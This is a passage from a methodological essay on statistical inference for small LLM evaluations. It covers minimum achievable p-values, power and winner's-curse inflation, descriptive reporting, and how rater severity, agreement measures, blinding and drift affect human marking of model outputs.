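The benchmark's main comparison is between two agent frameworks (programs that organise a model's work into steps). MathModelAgent averaged 61.9 out of 100 and LLM-MM-Agent 54.3. MathModelAgent was ahead on five dimensions and behind on two, for which the same test gives p = 0.38. Yet the frameworks differed by 51 points on innovativeness and by 37.5 points, in the other direction, on structure. The high p-value reflects only that they are strong on different dimensions.

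For a claim about how the models do on such problems, each problem is one observation, so there are three. Each observation has a positive or negative sign, which gives 2³ = 8 possible patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/8 = 0.25, so no result on three problems could have been significant in this test.

The published averages also don't show how the tasks differed. The two sets of task scores below are invented, but both match the models' published averages of 0.56 and 0.34.

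| Task | Even lead: Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Difference | One big win: Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | +0.22 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | +0.24 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |

With the even lead, flipping the signs in every possible way gives p = 0.25. With one big win it gives p = 1, because all eight sign patterns produce an average gap at least as large as the observed one. Both cases are compatible with 0.016, and someone choosing a model would want to know which had happened.

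Student's t-test has no such lower limit. It would give p = 0.003 for the even lead, because it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve and the three values are close enough together to imply a narrow one. Three values are too few to check whether the differences follow a bell curve.

### The smallest possible p-values

An evaluator can work out the smallest possible p-value before running anything. If both tools run on the same n cases, it is 2/2ⁿ. If each tool runs on its own n cases, a rank test ranks all 2n scores and measures how far the two tools' scores separate. With three cases each, the first tool's scores can take three of the six ranks in 20 ways. Two of those ways separate the tools completely, so the minimum is 2/20 = 0.10.

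| Cases per tool | Same cases for both tools | Different cases for each tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.0006 |

These values are two-sided, so they include equally extreme results in either direction. A one-sided test halves them, but the evaluator must have chosen the direction in advance and be willing to ignore a large difference the other way.

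The table makes using different cases for each tool look better than it is. With four cases per tool, the p-value can be as low as 0.029 only if every score of one tool is better than every score of the other. When cases vary as much as the law firm's contracts did, this will hardly ever happen, even if one tool is clearly better. Running both tools on the same cases removes most of that variation from the comparison.

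Comparing many models requires an even smaller p-value. Nine models make 36 pairs, and a standard correction then requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36 = 0.0014. Even a model that beat another on every case would need at least 11 cases to meet that threshold.

### Low power and exaggerated effects

Even when a significant result is possible, it may be unlikely. Power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. For example, it could be the probability that a sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size, detects a difference between two tools when one truly does better on 80% of cases.

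| Cases | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Power | Average win rate in significant studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 26% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 38% | 93% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% | 83% |

A study with six cases would miss this large advantage about three times in four, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence against it. A significant result overstates the advantage, because only six wins out of six reach the threshold. Every significant study of this size therefore reports a 100% win rate for a tool that wins 80% of the time. Each study may be honest, but paying attention only to the significant studies exaggerates the advantage.

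With a smaller advantage, even the direction of a significant result becomes doubtful. If the better tool wins on 60% of cases, about 5% of six-case studies produce a significant result, and the worse tool comes out ahead in one in twelve of those.

Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland (2019), in *Inferential Statistics as Descriptive Statistics*, call this inflation the "winner's curse" and illustrate it with a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. The original effects were on average about twice as large as those in the repeats, and only 35 of the 97 originally significant results were significant again. The other 62 were not necessarily false. If 70% of the original effects were real and the repeats had 50% power, about 34 real effects would have reached significance again, along with one or two false ones.

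Giving up p-values would not stop selective reporting, because people can also choose which results to report by their size. If an evaluator tries eight prompts on 20 messages and reports the best score, that score is high partly by luck.

### Fourteen autobiographies

Two studies from 2026 had few cases and mostly claimed only what those cases could support. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested whether an LLM predicts a person's behaviour better when given a written description of how that person reasons. The subjects were 14 historical figures with published autobiographies, including Saint Augustine and the Jamaican nurse Mary Seacole. Gulaya's software wrote a description of about 5,000 words from half of each book. The other half supplied 39 questions about how each person had acted, and five LLM judges scored the predictions from 1 to 5.

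Before scoring anything, Gulaya fixed the method of analysis. It averaged the scores over questions and judges, so that each subject counted once and the sample size was 14 rather than 546 questions. Gulaya planned one significance test and declared everything else descriptive. The test compared each subject's score when the model had the description plus a list of facts from the book with the score when it had neither. The 14 differences were:

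+1.51, +1.38, +1.11, +1.05, +0.82, +0.78, +0.59, +0.52, +0.25, +0.15, +0.11, +0.10, −0.32, −0.35

The two negative differences rank fifth and sixth in absolute size, counting from the smallest, so W = 5 + 6 = 11. Of the 16,384 possible sign patterns, 110 give a W of 11 or less, so p = 110/16,384 = 0.007. The average gain is 0.55 points, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.89.

The list of differences contains more information than the p-value. The nine subjects the model knew least about, as measured by its score without help, had the nine largest gains. They gained 0.89 on average, the figure Gulaya emphasises, while the other five changed by −0.06 on average. A single average for all 14 would hide this split, as it would have hidden the two clusters in the assurance-case scores.

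The planned test also does not show whether the description or the facts produced the gain. According to Gulaya's table of scores, the facts alone raised the average by 0.47 and the description alone by 0.43, but adding the description to the facts raised it by only 0.08. An unplanned Wilcoxon test on that last comparison would give a p-value of about 0.04, which many readers would take as proof that the description is worth adding. The estimated gain of 0.08 points on a five-point scale is more useful to someone deciding whether to build a description.

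Gulaya partly departed from the plan by giving further p-values in footnotes, including one of 0.000009 for the relation between the model's starting score and the gain. Gulaya explains that most of this relation is arithmetical. Final scores were about 2.4 for everyone, so subjects with lower starting scores were bound to gain more.

In the limitations section, Gulaya describes the 14 people as a selected sample and warns that results may differ for modern lives, other kinds of writing and other models. But elsewhere Gulaya writes that the description "works for any subject regardless of pretraining coverage", although two of the 14 subjects did worse with it.

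### Twenty-two expert reviews

Ahmadi, Shi and Banad (2026) claimed less in *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model*. Ecological momentary assessment asks people several times a day how they feel and what they have been doing. The researchers built a tool that combines a simple statistical model with a small LLM to choose the next six questions and when to ask them. An expert compared the tool's output with the unmodified LLM's on 22 cases, and preferred the tool in 15 and the LLM in five, with two ties.

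Ahmadi and colleagues report that the hybrid won 75% of the 20 decisive verdicts, with a Wilson interval of 53.1% to 88.8%. They did not report a sign test, which would give p = 0.04. They call the review "formative", meaning that it helped them develop the tool but does not validate it.

There were good reasons for caution. The expert preferred the hybrid in 68% of all 22 reviews, with an interval from 47% to 84%, so the treatment of ties matters. The expert was a co-author and may have known which output was which. Ahmadi and colleagues had also set no stopping rule for the review, which was still going on. A p-value is valid only if the number of cases did not depend on the results, and someone who stops when the results look good will find significance too often.

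The 22 cases came from only eight people, and cases from the same person may resemble each other, so Ahmadi and colleagues also used a bootstrap that resampled whole people with all their cases. It gave a range from 57.1% to 94.1%, which they label descriptive. For similar ranges elsewhere in the paper, based on six people, they explain that six is too few for a confidence interval. The label means the range can't be relied on to contain the true value 95% of the time.

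On 75 cases, the hybrid scored 0.832 for its choice of questions, slightly below the 0.852 of the statistical model alone. The expert had also seen the forecasts and explanations, so they could prefer the complete output even if the choices were slightly worse. Reporting the two results separately was more informative than combining them into one verdict.

### The case for always quantifying uncertainty

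Chandrahas wants every evaluation to report how uncertain its scores are, and uses a published table of nine models to show why. The models scored between 69.4% and 89.9% on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight score differences between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

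| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |

The adjusted p-values are identical because Holm's correction never gives a smaller adjusted p-value to a comparison with a larger raw one. Without correction, all three p-values would have been below 0.05. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so he could not pair the answers by question. Pairing would probably have made some of these gaps significant. Even so, if a one-point gap is doubtful with 14,042 questions, small evaluations cannot establish one.

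The best evidence for this position comes from a journal that tried the opposite. In 2015 the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values and confidence intervals and asked authors for strong descriptive statistics instead. *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* examines the 31 articles the journal published in 2016. Seven of them reported a total of 64 differences between groups, measured in standard deviations. By the usual criterion, 32 of these were not significant, including 20 of the 29 that psychologists would call small.

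Small studies often miss real effects, so those counts do not mean that half the effects were imaginary. The more serious finding is that authors described their own participants accurately and then generalised beyond them. In one article, students who had taken part in a brief exercise earned grades 0.24 standard deviations higher than other students (p = 0.064). The article correctly called this a small difference between the two groups, but concluded that such exercises "can yield significant effects in educational contexts". It reported no confidence interval for the difference. Most of the articles gave only the total number of participants, so readers had to guess the group sizes to calculate an interval themselves.

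But, as with the 96 comparisons of assurance cases, an uncertainty figure helps only if the unit of analysis is right. Zhu and colleagues' p-value made three tasks look like stronger evidence than they were.

### Estimates instead of tests

Arawjo also wants every report to include uncertainty, but puts confidence intervals and effect sizes ahead of significance tests. The evalstats package still offers p-values because journals and reviewers may expect them, though users can switch them off. Arawjo argues that a test shows only whether a difference might be zero, when most people need to know how large it is. Gulaya's results support this, since the gains of 0.55 and 0.08 are both significant at 0.05 but only the first is large enough to matter to most users.

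An evaluator can also estimate the median difference when there are too few tasks for a test to reach significance. If the tasks are a random sample, the range from the smallest to the largest of the n differences contains the population median with probability 1 − 2/2ⁿ. For three tasks that is 75%, for five 94% and for six 97%. An evaluator with three tasks can therefore report the range as a 75% confidence interval for the median difference, which is weak evidence but better than a test that could never have been significant.

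But intervals rest on the same assumptions as tests, so a 95% interval calculated from StatABench's seven dimensions would have been just as wrong as the p-value. Many readers also check only whether an interval includes zero, which amounts to a test. When an LLM does the scoring, neither method corrects for the judge's bias. Arawjo considers tests on uncorrected LLM scores the most dangerous common practice, and StatABench's test was one of these. If Gemini 3 Pro scored one model's reports higher because of their style, that alone could have put the model ahead on all seven dimensions.

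### What medicine recommends for pilot trials

Medical researchers have faced the same question for longer, because they often run a small trial before a large one. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) gives guidance for reporting these pilot trials. The guidance extends CONSORT, a widely used checklist for randomised trials. ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, still lists the extension alongside the latest version of the checklist on its resource page, *CONSORT 2025 statement*.

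A pilot is meant to show whether the large trial is feasible, for example whether enough patients will join and stay. It is usually too small to show whether the treatment works, so Eldridge and colleagues advise against formal hypothesis tests of effectiveness. They also drop subgroup analyses from the checklist. Pilot reports should still go beyond description by giving estimates with an expression of uncertainty, such as a 95% interval. Estimated treatment effects would typically have intervals but no p-values.

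Under the guidance, researchers should also justify the number of participants and, where relevant, state in advance what results would lead them to go ahead. It cites one suggestion for basing the size of the pilot on the effect that the main trial is designed to detect: 10 people per group for a large effect, 15 for medium, 25 for small and 75 for very small. Even these pilots are mainly meant to measure how much outcomes vary, which researchers need to know to plan the main trial.

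The expert review by Ahmadi and colleagues fits this model well because it reports an interval without a p-value and includes a plan for more reviews. Most small evaluations of LLM tools don't fit, because no larger study follows them. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticises medical studies that are called pilots only because they are small or took place at one centre. The same criticism applies to a vendor that tests a tool on ten documents, calls this a pilot and then announces that the tool is more accurate than its rivals. Calling the test a pilot does not excuse the lack of evidence for this claim about effectiveness.

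### Reading every figure as a description

Amrhein and colleagues take the strongest position. They argue that p-values and intervals describe how one set of data relates to one set of assumptions, and that a single study hardly ever justifies a general conclusion. Those assumptions include much more than the hypothesis of no difference, so a small p-value may arise because the tools differ, but also because the sample was not random, someone mixed up the labels or a measuring device had a loose cable. For the same reason, they do not believe that 95% intervals from imperfect studies contain the true value 95% of the time.

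They also show that a significance threshold is a poor way to judge whether studies agree. If two studies of the same real effect each have 80% power, one will be significant and the other not in about a third of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). They recommend reporting exact p-values without labelling results significant or non-significant, along with the data, the methods and everything that went wrong. Trafimow, one of the three, was an editor of the journal that banned p-values, but here he and his co-authors would keep p-values as descriptions.

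Treating a p-value as a description helps with external validity, which no formula covers. Gulaya's p-value of 0.007 comes from 14 autobiographers and one LLM, and calling it a description discourages readers from applying it to today's users. The approach works less well for StatABench, because even as a description, its p-value of 0.016 depends on the implausible assumption that seven scores of the same reports are independent. "Ahead on all seven dimensions" describes the result better.

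The view also offers little help to someone who has to decide from one study. Amrhein and colleagues accept fixed thresholds for routine decisions such as stopping a production line, and some software decisions are similar. Suppose a company releases a new version of its tool only if it passes at least 19 of 20 test cases. A version that is right 95% of the time has a 74% chance of passing this check, and one that is right 80% of the time has a 7% chance. The company can then decide whether those error rates are acceptable, which a description of the 20 results would not reveal.

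### When a description is enough

The four positions differ less once the evaluator has written down the claim. A description is enough if the claim is only about the cases tested. "On these three problems, the judge gave Qwen3-235B a higher average score on every dimension" is true whatever the p-value. Zhu and colleagues needed little more than this, since they wanted to know whether the judge would favour the model they believed to be stronger. To show that the judge does so reliably, they would need more problems and more pairs of models.

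A description is also enough when the evaluator has tested every case of interest. If a company uses 12 contract templates and will never use others, its results on all 12 have no sampling error. Testing 10 of the 12, chosen at random, would leave some sampling error, but the standard error would be only √(2/12) = 0.41 times the usual one. In both cases, noise between runs still matters if the company will run the tool again.

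Finally, a study may be exploratory. Gulaya's finding that the gains went to little-known people is a reason to recruit new subjects, both little-known and well-known, and test the difference. Using the same 14 people to discover the pattern and confirm it would be circular. Exploratory results need a clear label in the abstract as well as the methods section, because the errors in the psychology articles were mostly in their titles, abstracts and conclusions.

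### When it is not

Rankings need statistical inference if readers will use them to predict performance on other cases, but an overall test is not enough. On StatABench's 404 short questions, Zhu and colleagues compared nine models across 18 topics with a Friedman test, which ranks the models within each topic and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. Scores ranged from 25.5% to 68.6%, and the p-value was about three in a billion, but the test shows only that the models were not all equally good. It does not support ranking GPT-5.1 (68.6%) above Claude Sonnet 4.5 (66.3%) at the top. Based on those totals, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +9 points. GPT-5.1 was ahead on seven topics, Claude was ahead on six, and they tied on five.

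Readers also take "outperforms" to apply beyond the test. An author with four cases can write "scored higher on all four". "Outperforms" requires enough independent cases for an interval that excludes zero, and a reason to think the cases represent the ones readers care about. An evaluator who expects to make such a claim should first check the smallest possible p-value and collect more cases if it is above 0.05.

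Deployment decisions concern future cases, so describing past cases cannot settle them. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Ahmadi and colleagues used their 22 reviews to keep the hybrid in a portal for further expert review, which takes few resources and is easy to reverse. An interval that starts at 53% is adequate for that, but not for sending the tool's questions to people with depression, which the researchers do not suggest. When a mistake could do serious harm, the evaluator should look at the unfavourable end of the interval rather than the average.

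### What a descriptive report has to show

A paper with few cases has room to print every value. Gulaya's table gives each subject's score in each condition, so readers can recalculate the test, find the split between well-known and little-known subjects, and see how little the description added to the facts. StatABench's table gives dimension averages, so readers can't do any of this for the three tasks. A table with one row per task, one column per model and one column for the difference would have been smaller.

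The report should give the paired difference for each case, because a difference between two averages may come from a single case. It should also give the range of these differences and warn that new cases may fall outside it. If the cases are a random sample, the next case has a probability of (n − 1)/(n + 1) of falling within the range of the first n. That is 50% after three cases, 67% after five and 82% after ten. Someone who has seen gains of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 should therefore expect the fourth to fall outside that range half the time.

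Evaluators also have to report how they chose the cases and whether anyone had seen results before the choice. Three problems picked at random from 30 support a cautious statement about the other 27, but not if they were picked because the stronger model did well on them. Zhu and colleagues write that they sampled their three tasks but don't explain how, so readers cannot tell how far the seven wins generalize, even to the rest of the benchmark.

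## Who marks the outputs: one expert, two raters, ten raters

A confidence interval is calculated as if the marks were correct, but human marks also depend on who gives them. That effect can't be measured from one person's scores. The law firm in the opening example had to guess how much lawyers differ in severity because only one lawyer had marked its summaries. Three evaluations of LLM tools, with one, two and ten raters, show how large such differences can be and which conclusions they affect.

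### One rater and 960 reviews

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can review assurance cases. Four models reviewed four published cases against four criteria, such as whether the argument is understandable and whether it follows the rules of its notation. Three kinds of prompt, each run five times, brought the total to 960 reviews (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5). The models are old, so only the way their reviews were marked matters here.

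There were no public reference answers, so people had to judge the reviews. Two co-authors separately marked a random sample, then met several times to agree on guidelines. One of them then marked all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. All 2,880 quality scores in the results come from that one person.

Yu and colleagues cite the use of two people as a safeguard against subjective marking. But they don't report the size of the sample both people marked or how closely their marks agreed, so readers can't tell whether the guidelines made their marking more consistent. The paper's agreement figures compare the four LLMs' own ratings of the cases, which matched about as often as expected by chance.

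They do not mention blinding when they describe the marking, and it would have been difficult. Two of the three prompts told the models to work step by step and to write down each problem in a formal notation, so anyone who knew the prompts could probably recognise most of the resulting reviews at a glance.

The table shows the rater's average marks over all cases, criteria and qualities. Lower is better.

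| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| Average | 3.22 | 2.28 | 2.29 |

The step-by-step prompts beat the plain prompt with all four models, by more than 0.9 points on average. Another rater would probably have found the same, though a rater who knows which prompt is expected to win may exaggerate its lead. DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.19 points, and a rater's mild preference for one model's style could create or hide a lead of that size. Yu and colleagues also conclude that the prompt with an example works best, but it scored practically the same on average as the prompt without one, so the marks don't support this conclusion, whoever gave them.

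If a harsher rater had marked everything half a point worse, these gaps would have stayed the same. But the average for the step-by-step prompts would have moved from 2.3, close to "mostly" informative or coherent, to 2.8, close to "moderately". The conclusion that the reviews are usually coherent, useful and informative therefore depends on how harshly one person marked them.

### Two raters and 40 outputs

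In part of Odu and colleagues' 2024 study of LLM-written assurance cases, two of the authors independently marked the 40 outputs from the prompt set-up they considered best, on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). Each figure for a system is an average over five outputs.

| System | GPT-4o, rater 1 | GPT-4o, rater 2 | GPT-4 Turbo, rater 1 | GPT-4 Turbo, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
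| ACAS Xu | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| BlueROV2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| GPCA | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| IM Software | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 2.85 |

Odu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters ordered each pair of outputs. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, usually with an adjustment for ties. It runs from −1 to 1. Odu and colleagues got 0.69 and concluded that the ratings were "consistent, reliable and similar".

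The two raters ordered the averages consistently but differed in level. Rater 1 was harsher, averaging 3.125 to rater 2's 2.675, and this 0.45-point difference was larger than the 0.30-point gap between the two models. Of the eight averages from each rater, rater 1's was higher in six. Each rater's averages form 28 pairs, and the two never ordered a pair in opposite ways, although four pairs are tied for one of the raters. Tau can't detect the difference in level, because adding a constant to all of one rater's marks leaves their order unchanged.

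This would have mattered if the raters had divided the work. If rater 1 had marked only GPT-4o and rater 2 only GPT-4 Turbo, the averages would have been 3.00 and 2.85, and GPT-4 Turbo would have seemed better. If they had swapped models, GPT-4o would have led by 0.75.

Because both raters marked every output, the difference in how strictly they marked cancels out when the two models are compared. Rater 1 put GPT-4o ahead by 0.25 points and rater 2 by 0.35. Both gave GPT-4o by far its largest lead on the messaging server (0.8 and 1.0), and both slightly preferred GPT-4 Turbo on the infusion pump. Either rater alone would have reached the same conclusion about these 40 outputs. The conclusion is much less certain for other systems, because the 95% interval for the average lead, based on four systems, runs from −0.42 to 1.02.

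#### What agreement measures leave out

Different agreement measures can give very different results for the same marks. Suppose one rater gives four outputs the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between their marks is 1, but their exact agreement is 0%.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | The order of the outputs | 1.00 |
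| Quadratic-weighted kappa | The size of the disagreements, relative to chance | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | Exact matches, relative to chance | −0.23 |
| Mean difference | The level of the marks | 1 point |

Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These raters never gave the same mark, but if their marks were paired at random, they would match 3 times in 16, so kappa is (0 − 0.1875)/(1 − 0.1875) = −0.23. Weighted kappa penalises a one-point disagreement much less than a three-point one. Here it is 0.71, which counts as "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale, even though the second rater is one point harsher on every output. An evaluator should therefore report the mean difference between raters alongside any other agreement measure.

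*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that the usual measures cannot separate random noise from consistent bias. It proposes a regression in which each mark depends on the grader, the model that wrote the output, and the combination of the two. The grader term measures how severe each grader is, and the combination term shows whether a grader favours one model. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, mainly to check LLM graders, but it also works for human graders.

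For the two raters of assurance cases, subtraction gives rough versions of the regression's estimates. The raters differ by 0.45 in severity and by 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 in how much they favour GPT-4o. Only the 0.10 affects the comparison between the models. The full regression would also give an interval for each figure and treat the marks as ordered categories, since the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5.

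### Ten raters and one demonstration

Raj (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision*, compared two tools that match students with supervisors, assess progress reports and flag students at risk. One was a plain chatbot running GPT-5. The other, called ASuS, ran the much smaller GPT-4o-mini inside a structured program with search filters, fixed output formats and steps that a person must approve. Ten raters with technical backgrounds watched a live demonstration of five scenarios on both systems, labelled A and B, and independently scored each system from 1 (fail) to 5 (excellent) on six dimensions.

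ASuS averaged 4.08 and the chatbot 1.23. Raj also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each rater's six differences, which shows what each rater would have concluded alone.

| Rater | p-value | Conclusion from this rater alone |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, E, F, G, H, I and J | 0.023 to 0.027 | ASuS is better |
| B | 0.072 | Not significant |
| D | 0.79 | Both systems fail, with almost no difference |

With six differences, the smallest p-value an exact test can give is 0.031. The published values are lower, probably because they come from a normal approximation, which gives values in this range when all six differences have the same sign. If so, eight of the ten raters preferred ASuS on every dimension. As in StatABench, the dimensions are not independent cases, so the p-values measure only how consistent each rater was about one demonstration.

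Rater D gave ASuS an average of 1.33 and the chatbot 1.17. Raj suggests that D may have applied a stricter standard or doubted that the demonstration was relevant to supervision. The raters had no practice session to compare how they used the scale, so nobody knows whether D misread the scale or saw a real problem. Raj kept D's ratings in the main result and reported that ASuS averages 4.39 without them.

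If Raj had picked one of these ten people at random, there would have been a one in ten chance of picking D and concluding that both systems were useless. With two raters, the chance of including D would have been one in five. If D had been included, the disagreement would have been obvious, but Raj couldn't have told which rater was unusual. Averaging D's score with a typical colleague's would have given ASuS about 2.9, a score neither of them would have agreed with. If D had been one of three raters, D's scores would have stood out.

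#### Low agreement on the marks, high agreement on the winner

The ten raters agreed poorly by the usual measures. Weighted kappa averaged 0.30 over the 45 pairs of raters, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.10. Raj attributes these low values to rater D, but D is in only 9 of the 45 pairs. Even if all nine had the lowest value in the study, −0.66, the other 36 would average only 0.54, so the other raters also differed in how they used the scale.

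The raters' disagreements mostly didn't affect the conclusion. Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 for the other system as a complete mismatch, even if both raters gave the chatbot a 1. For a comparison, listing which system each rater preferred and by how much is more useful than reporting a kappa.

#### Errors that all ten raters share

Using more raters reduces the error from some raters marking more harshly than others, but not the errors that all raters share. Raj chose the six dimensions to reflect the features of a structured program and writes that the larger model is "inherently disadvantaged" under them. For example, one dimension rewards checking and self-correction, but the chatbot had no separate steps for these. A hundred raters using the same dimensions would probably also have preferred ASuS.

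The neutral labels hid the systems' names, but the raters could probably still tell which was which, because one system displayed numerical scores and asked for approval while the other replied in prose. All ten raters also watched the same demonstration, so an output that happened to be unusually good or bad affected all of their ratings.

In a smaller test, five raters scored outputs from three of the scenarios under random labels. ASuS with GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.07 and the chatbot with GPT-5 averaged 2.67, a gap of 1.40 points instead of 2.85. This test left out the scenarios that relied most on approval steps and stored records, which may explain much of the drop. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the main study.

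### What can go wrong with a single expert

With one rater, the marks alone can't show how much of a score reflects the output's quality and how much reflects the rater's severity. The rater can also become stricter or more lenient over time. In describing the marking, Yu and colleagues do not mention the order in which the rater read the 960 reviews. Suppose the rater marked the four models one after another and grew steadily harsher, by half a point between the first review and the last. This drift alone would make the last model's average almost 0.4 points worse than the first's, twice DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4.1.

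A single rater's marks can also look more reliable than they are. Rater D's scores were consistent with one another, so nothing would have looked wrong in a study with only that rater.

#### Knowing which tool produced the output

The best evidence on the size of this problem comes from medical trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials, most with outcomes that required judgement. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average (95% interval 4% to 57%). For example, if blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded ones would typically have found 0.51. The effect varied widely between trials and was reversed in some.

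In a 2013 review of outcomes measured on scales, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by an average of 0.23 standard deviations across 16 trials. If marks on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, this bias would be roughly a quarter of a point, again more than DeepSeek-R1's lead.

A later study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), however, found no clear average difference in estimated effects between blinded and unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses. But trials differ in many ways besides blinding, so those that use both blinded and unblinded assessors provide a more direct test. None of this research concerns LLM outputs, so the size of the effect may differ there.

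#### A stake in the result

Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros (2026), in *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)*, describe a method for dividing programming work among three LLM tools. The first author used it to build a small application that displays climate data, then rated the application's quality. Four of the six ratings were "High", one was "Moderate", and the sixth, for speed, was "improved". The authors acknowledge the risk of observer bias and call the ratings indicative.

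These ratings depended on the rater's judgement. The application's software environment broke during development, which lowered the rating for reliability. An LLM tool then rewrote the start-up script to cope with such failures, which earned a "High" for flexibility. An independent rater might have counted the incident mainly as a fault. Publishing loading times from before and after the change would have made the rater's opinion on speed unnecessary.

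Nyyssölä, Mazhar and colleagues (2026) also had a stake in their result. In *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery*, an LLM agent tried to install 83 log anomaly detection tools and gave the top grade only to LogLead, which some of the researchers had written. They disclose that LogLead is maintained for research and teaching, and offer this as a reason for its success. The stake matters less here because the grade depends mainly on whether the software installs and runs, which anyone can check by repeating the installation.

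### Checks for a study with one expert

An evaluator who can't afford a second expert for every output still has several options, and each deals with different problems.

| Remedy | Severity | Drift | Knowing the tool | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric fixed in advance | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect | Prevents later changes to the criteria |
| Hidden tool names | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if the outputs look alike | Reduces its influence |
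| Random order | No effect | Spreads it over the tools | No effect | No effect |
| Re-marking after a delay | No effect | Measures it | No effect | No effect |
| Second rater on a sample | Measures the difference | Can reveal it | Can reveal it if the second rater is blind | Can reveal it if the second rater is independent |
| Published outputs and marks | Others can check | Others can check | Others can check | Others can check |

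#### A rubric fixed in advance

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) evaluates university policies on AI rather than a tool, but it shows what one careful person can achieve. Poudyal asked whether the public documents of five Australian universities would settle 15 scenarios, such as an AI system attending a class for a student. Poudyal gave each of the 75 combinations of university and scenario six scores from 0 to 3, and a fixed rule turned the scores into a verdict. Poudyal froze the documents, scenarios, scoring guide and rule on 20 July 2026, the day before marking began, and afterwards checked every score against the evidence and every verdict against the rule.

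These steps can catch a misapplied rule, a score without evidence or a change in the criteria, but they can't show whether another reader would have given the same scores. Poudyal acknowledges that there was no second coder and makes no claim about reliability between coders.

In the published results, Poudyal judged 55 of the 75 combinations indeterminate. In 30 of them, the only serious failure was a score of 1, one point below the required minimum, for whether the documents gave someone clear authority to decide. A slightly more generous reader could have given all 30 a score of 2, leaving them with no serious failure. A second coder with little time should therefore start with those 30 scores.

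#### Hidden names and random order

To blind the expert, someone else can remove the tools' names, put the outputs into the same format and shuffle them. This would have been easy for most of the outputs in these studies. If the outputs might still reveal their source, the evaluator can ask the expert, after marking, to guess which tool produced each one. With two tools, 15 correct guesses out of 20 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.04) and would suggest that the blinding had failed.

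Shuffling also protects against drift. If the expert becomes harsher over time, the change lowers all the tools' scores about equally, so drift adds some noise to the comparison but no consistent bias.

#### Marking some outputs twice

The expert can re-mark a random subset after a few weeks without seeing the original marks. Suppose the expert re-marks 30 outputs and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 95% interval for the average change then extends 0.3 points either side, so the check can detect a large drift in marking but not a small one. The size of the individual changes also shows how much the expert's marks vary for the same output. The check will not detect an expert who is always too harsh or always prefers the same tool.

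#### A second rater on a sample

With two raters, it takes fairly few outputs to measure how much they differ in severity, but more to measure how much they differ in their preference for a tool. Suppose two raters both mark the same 40 outputs, 20 from each of two tools, and the differences between their marks again have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The marks give the difference in severity to within 0.26 points, but the difference in how much the raters favour one tool only to within 0.51. Estimating the second difference as precisely as the first would take about four times as many outputs.

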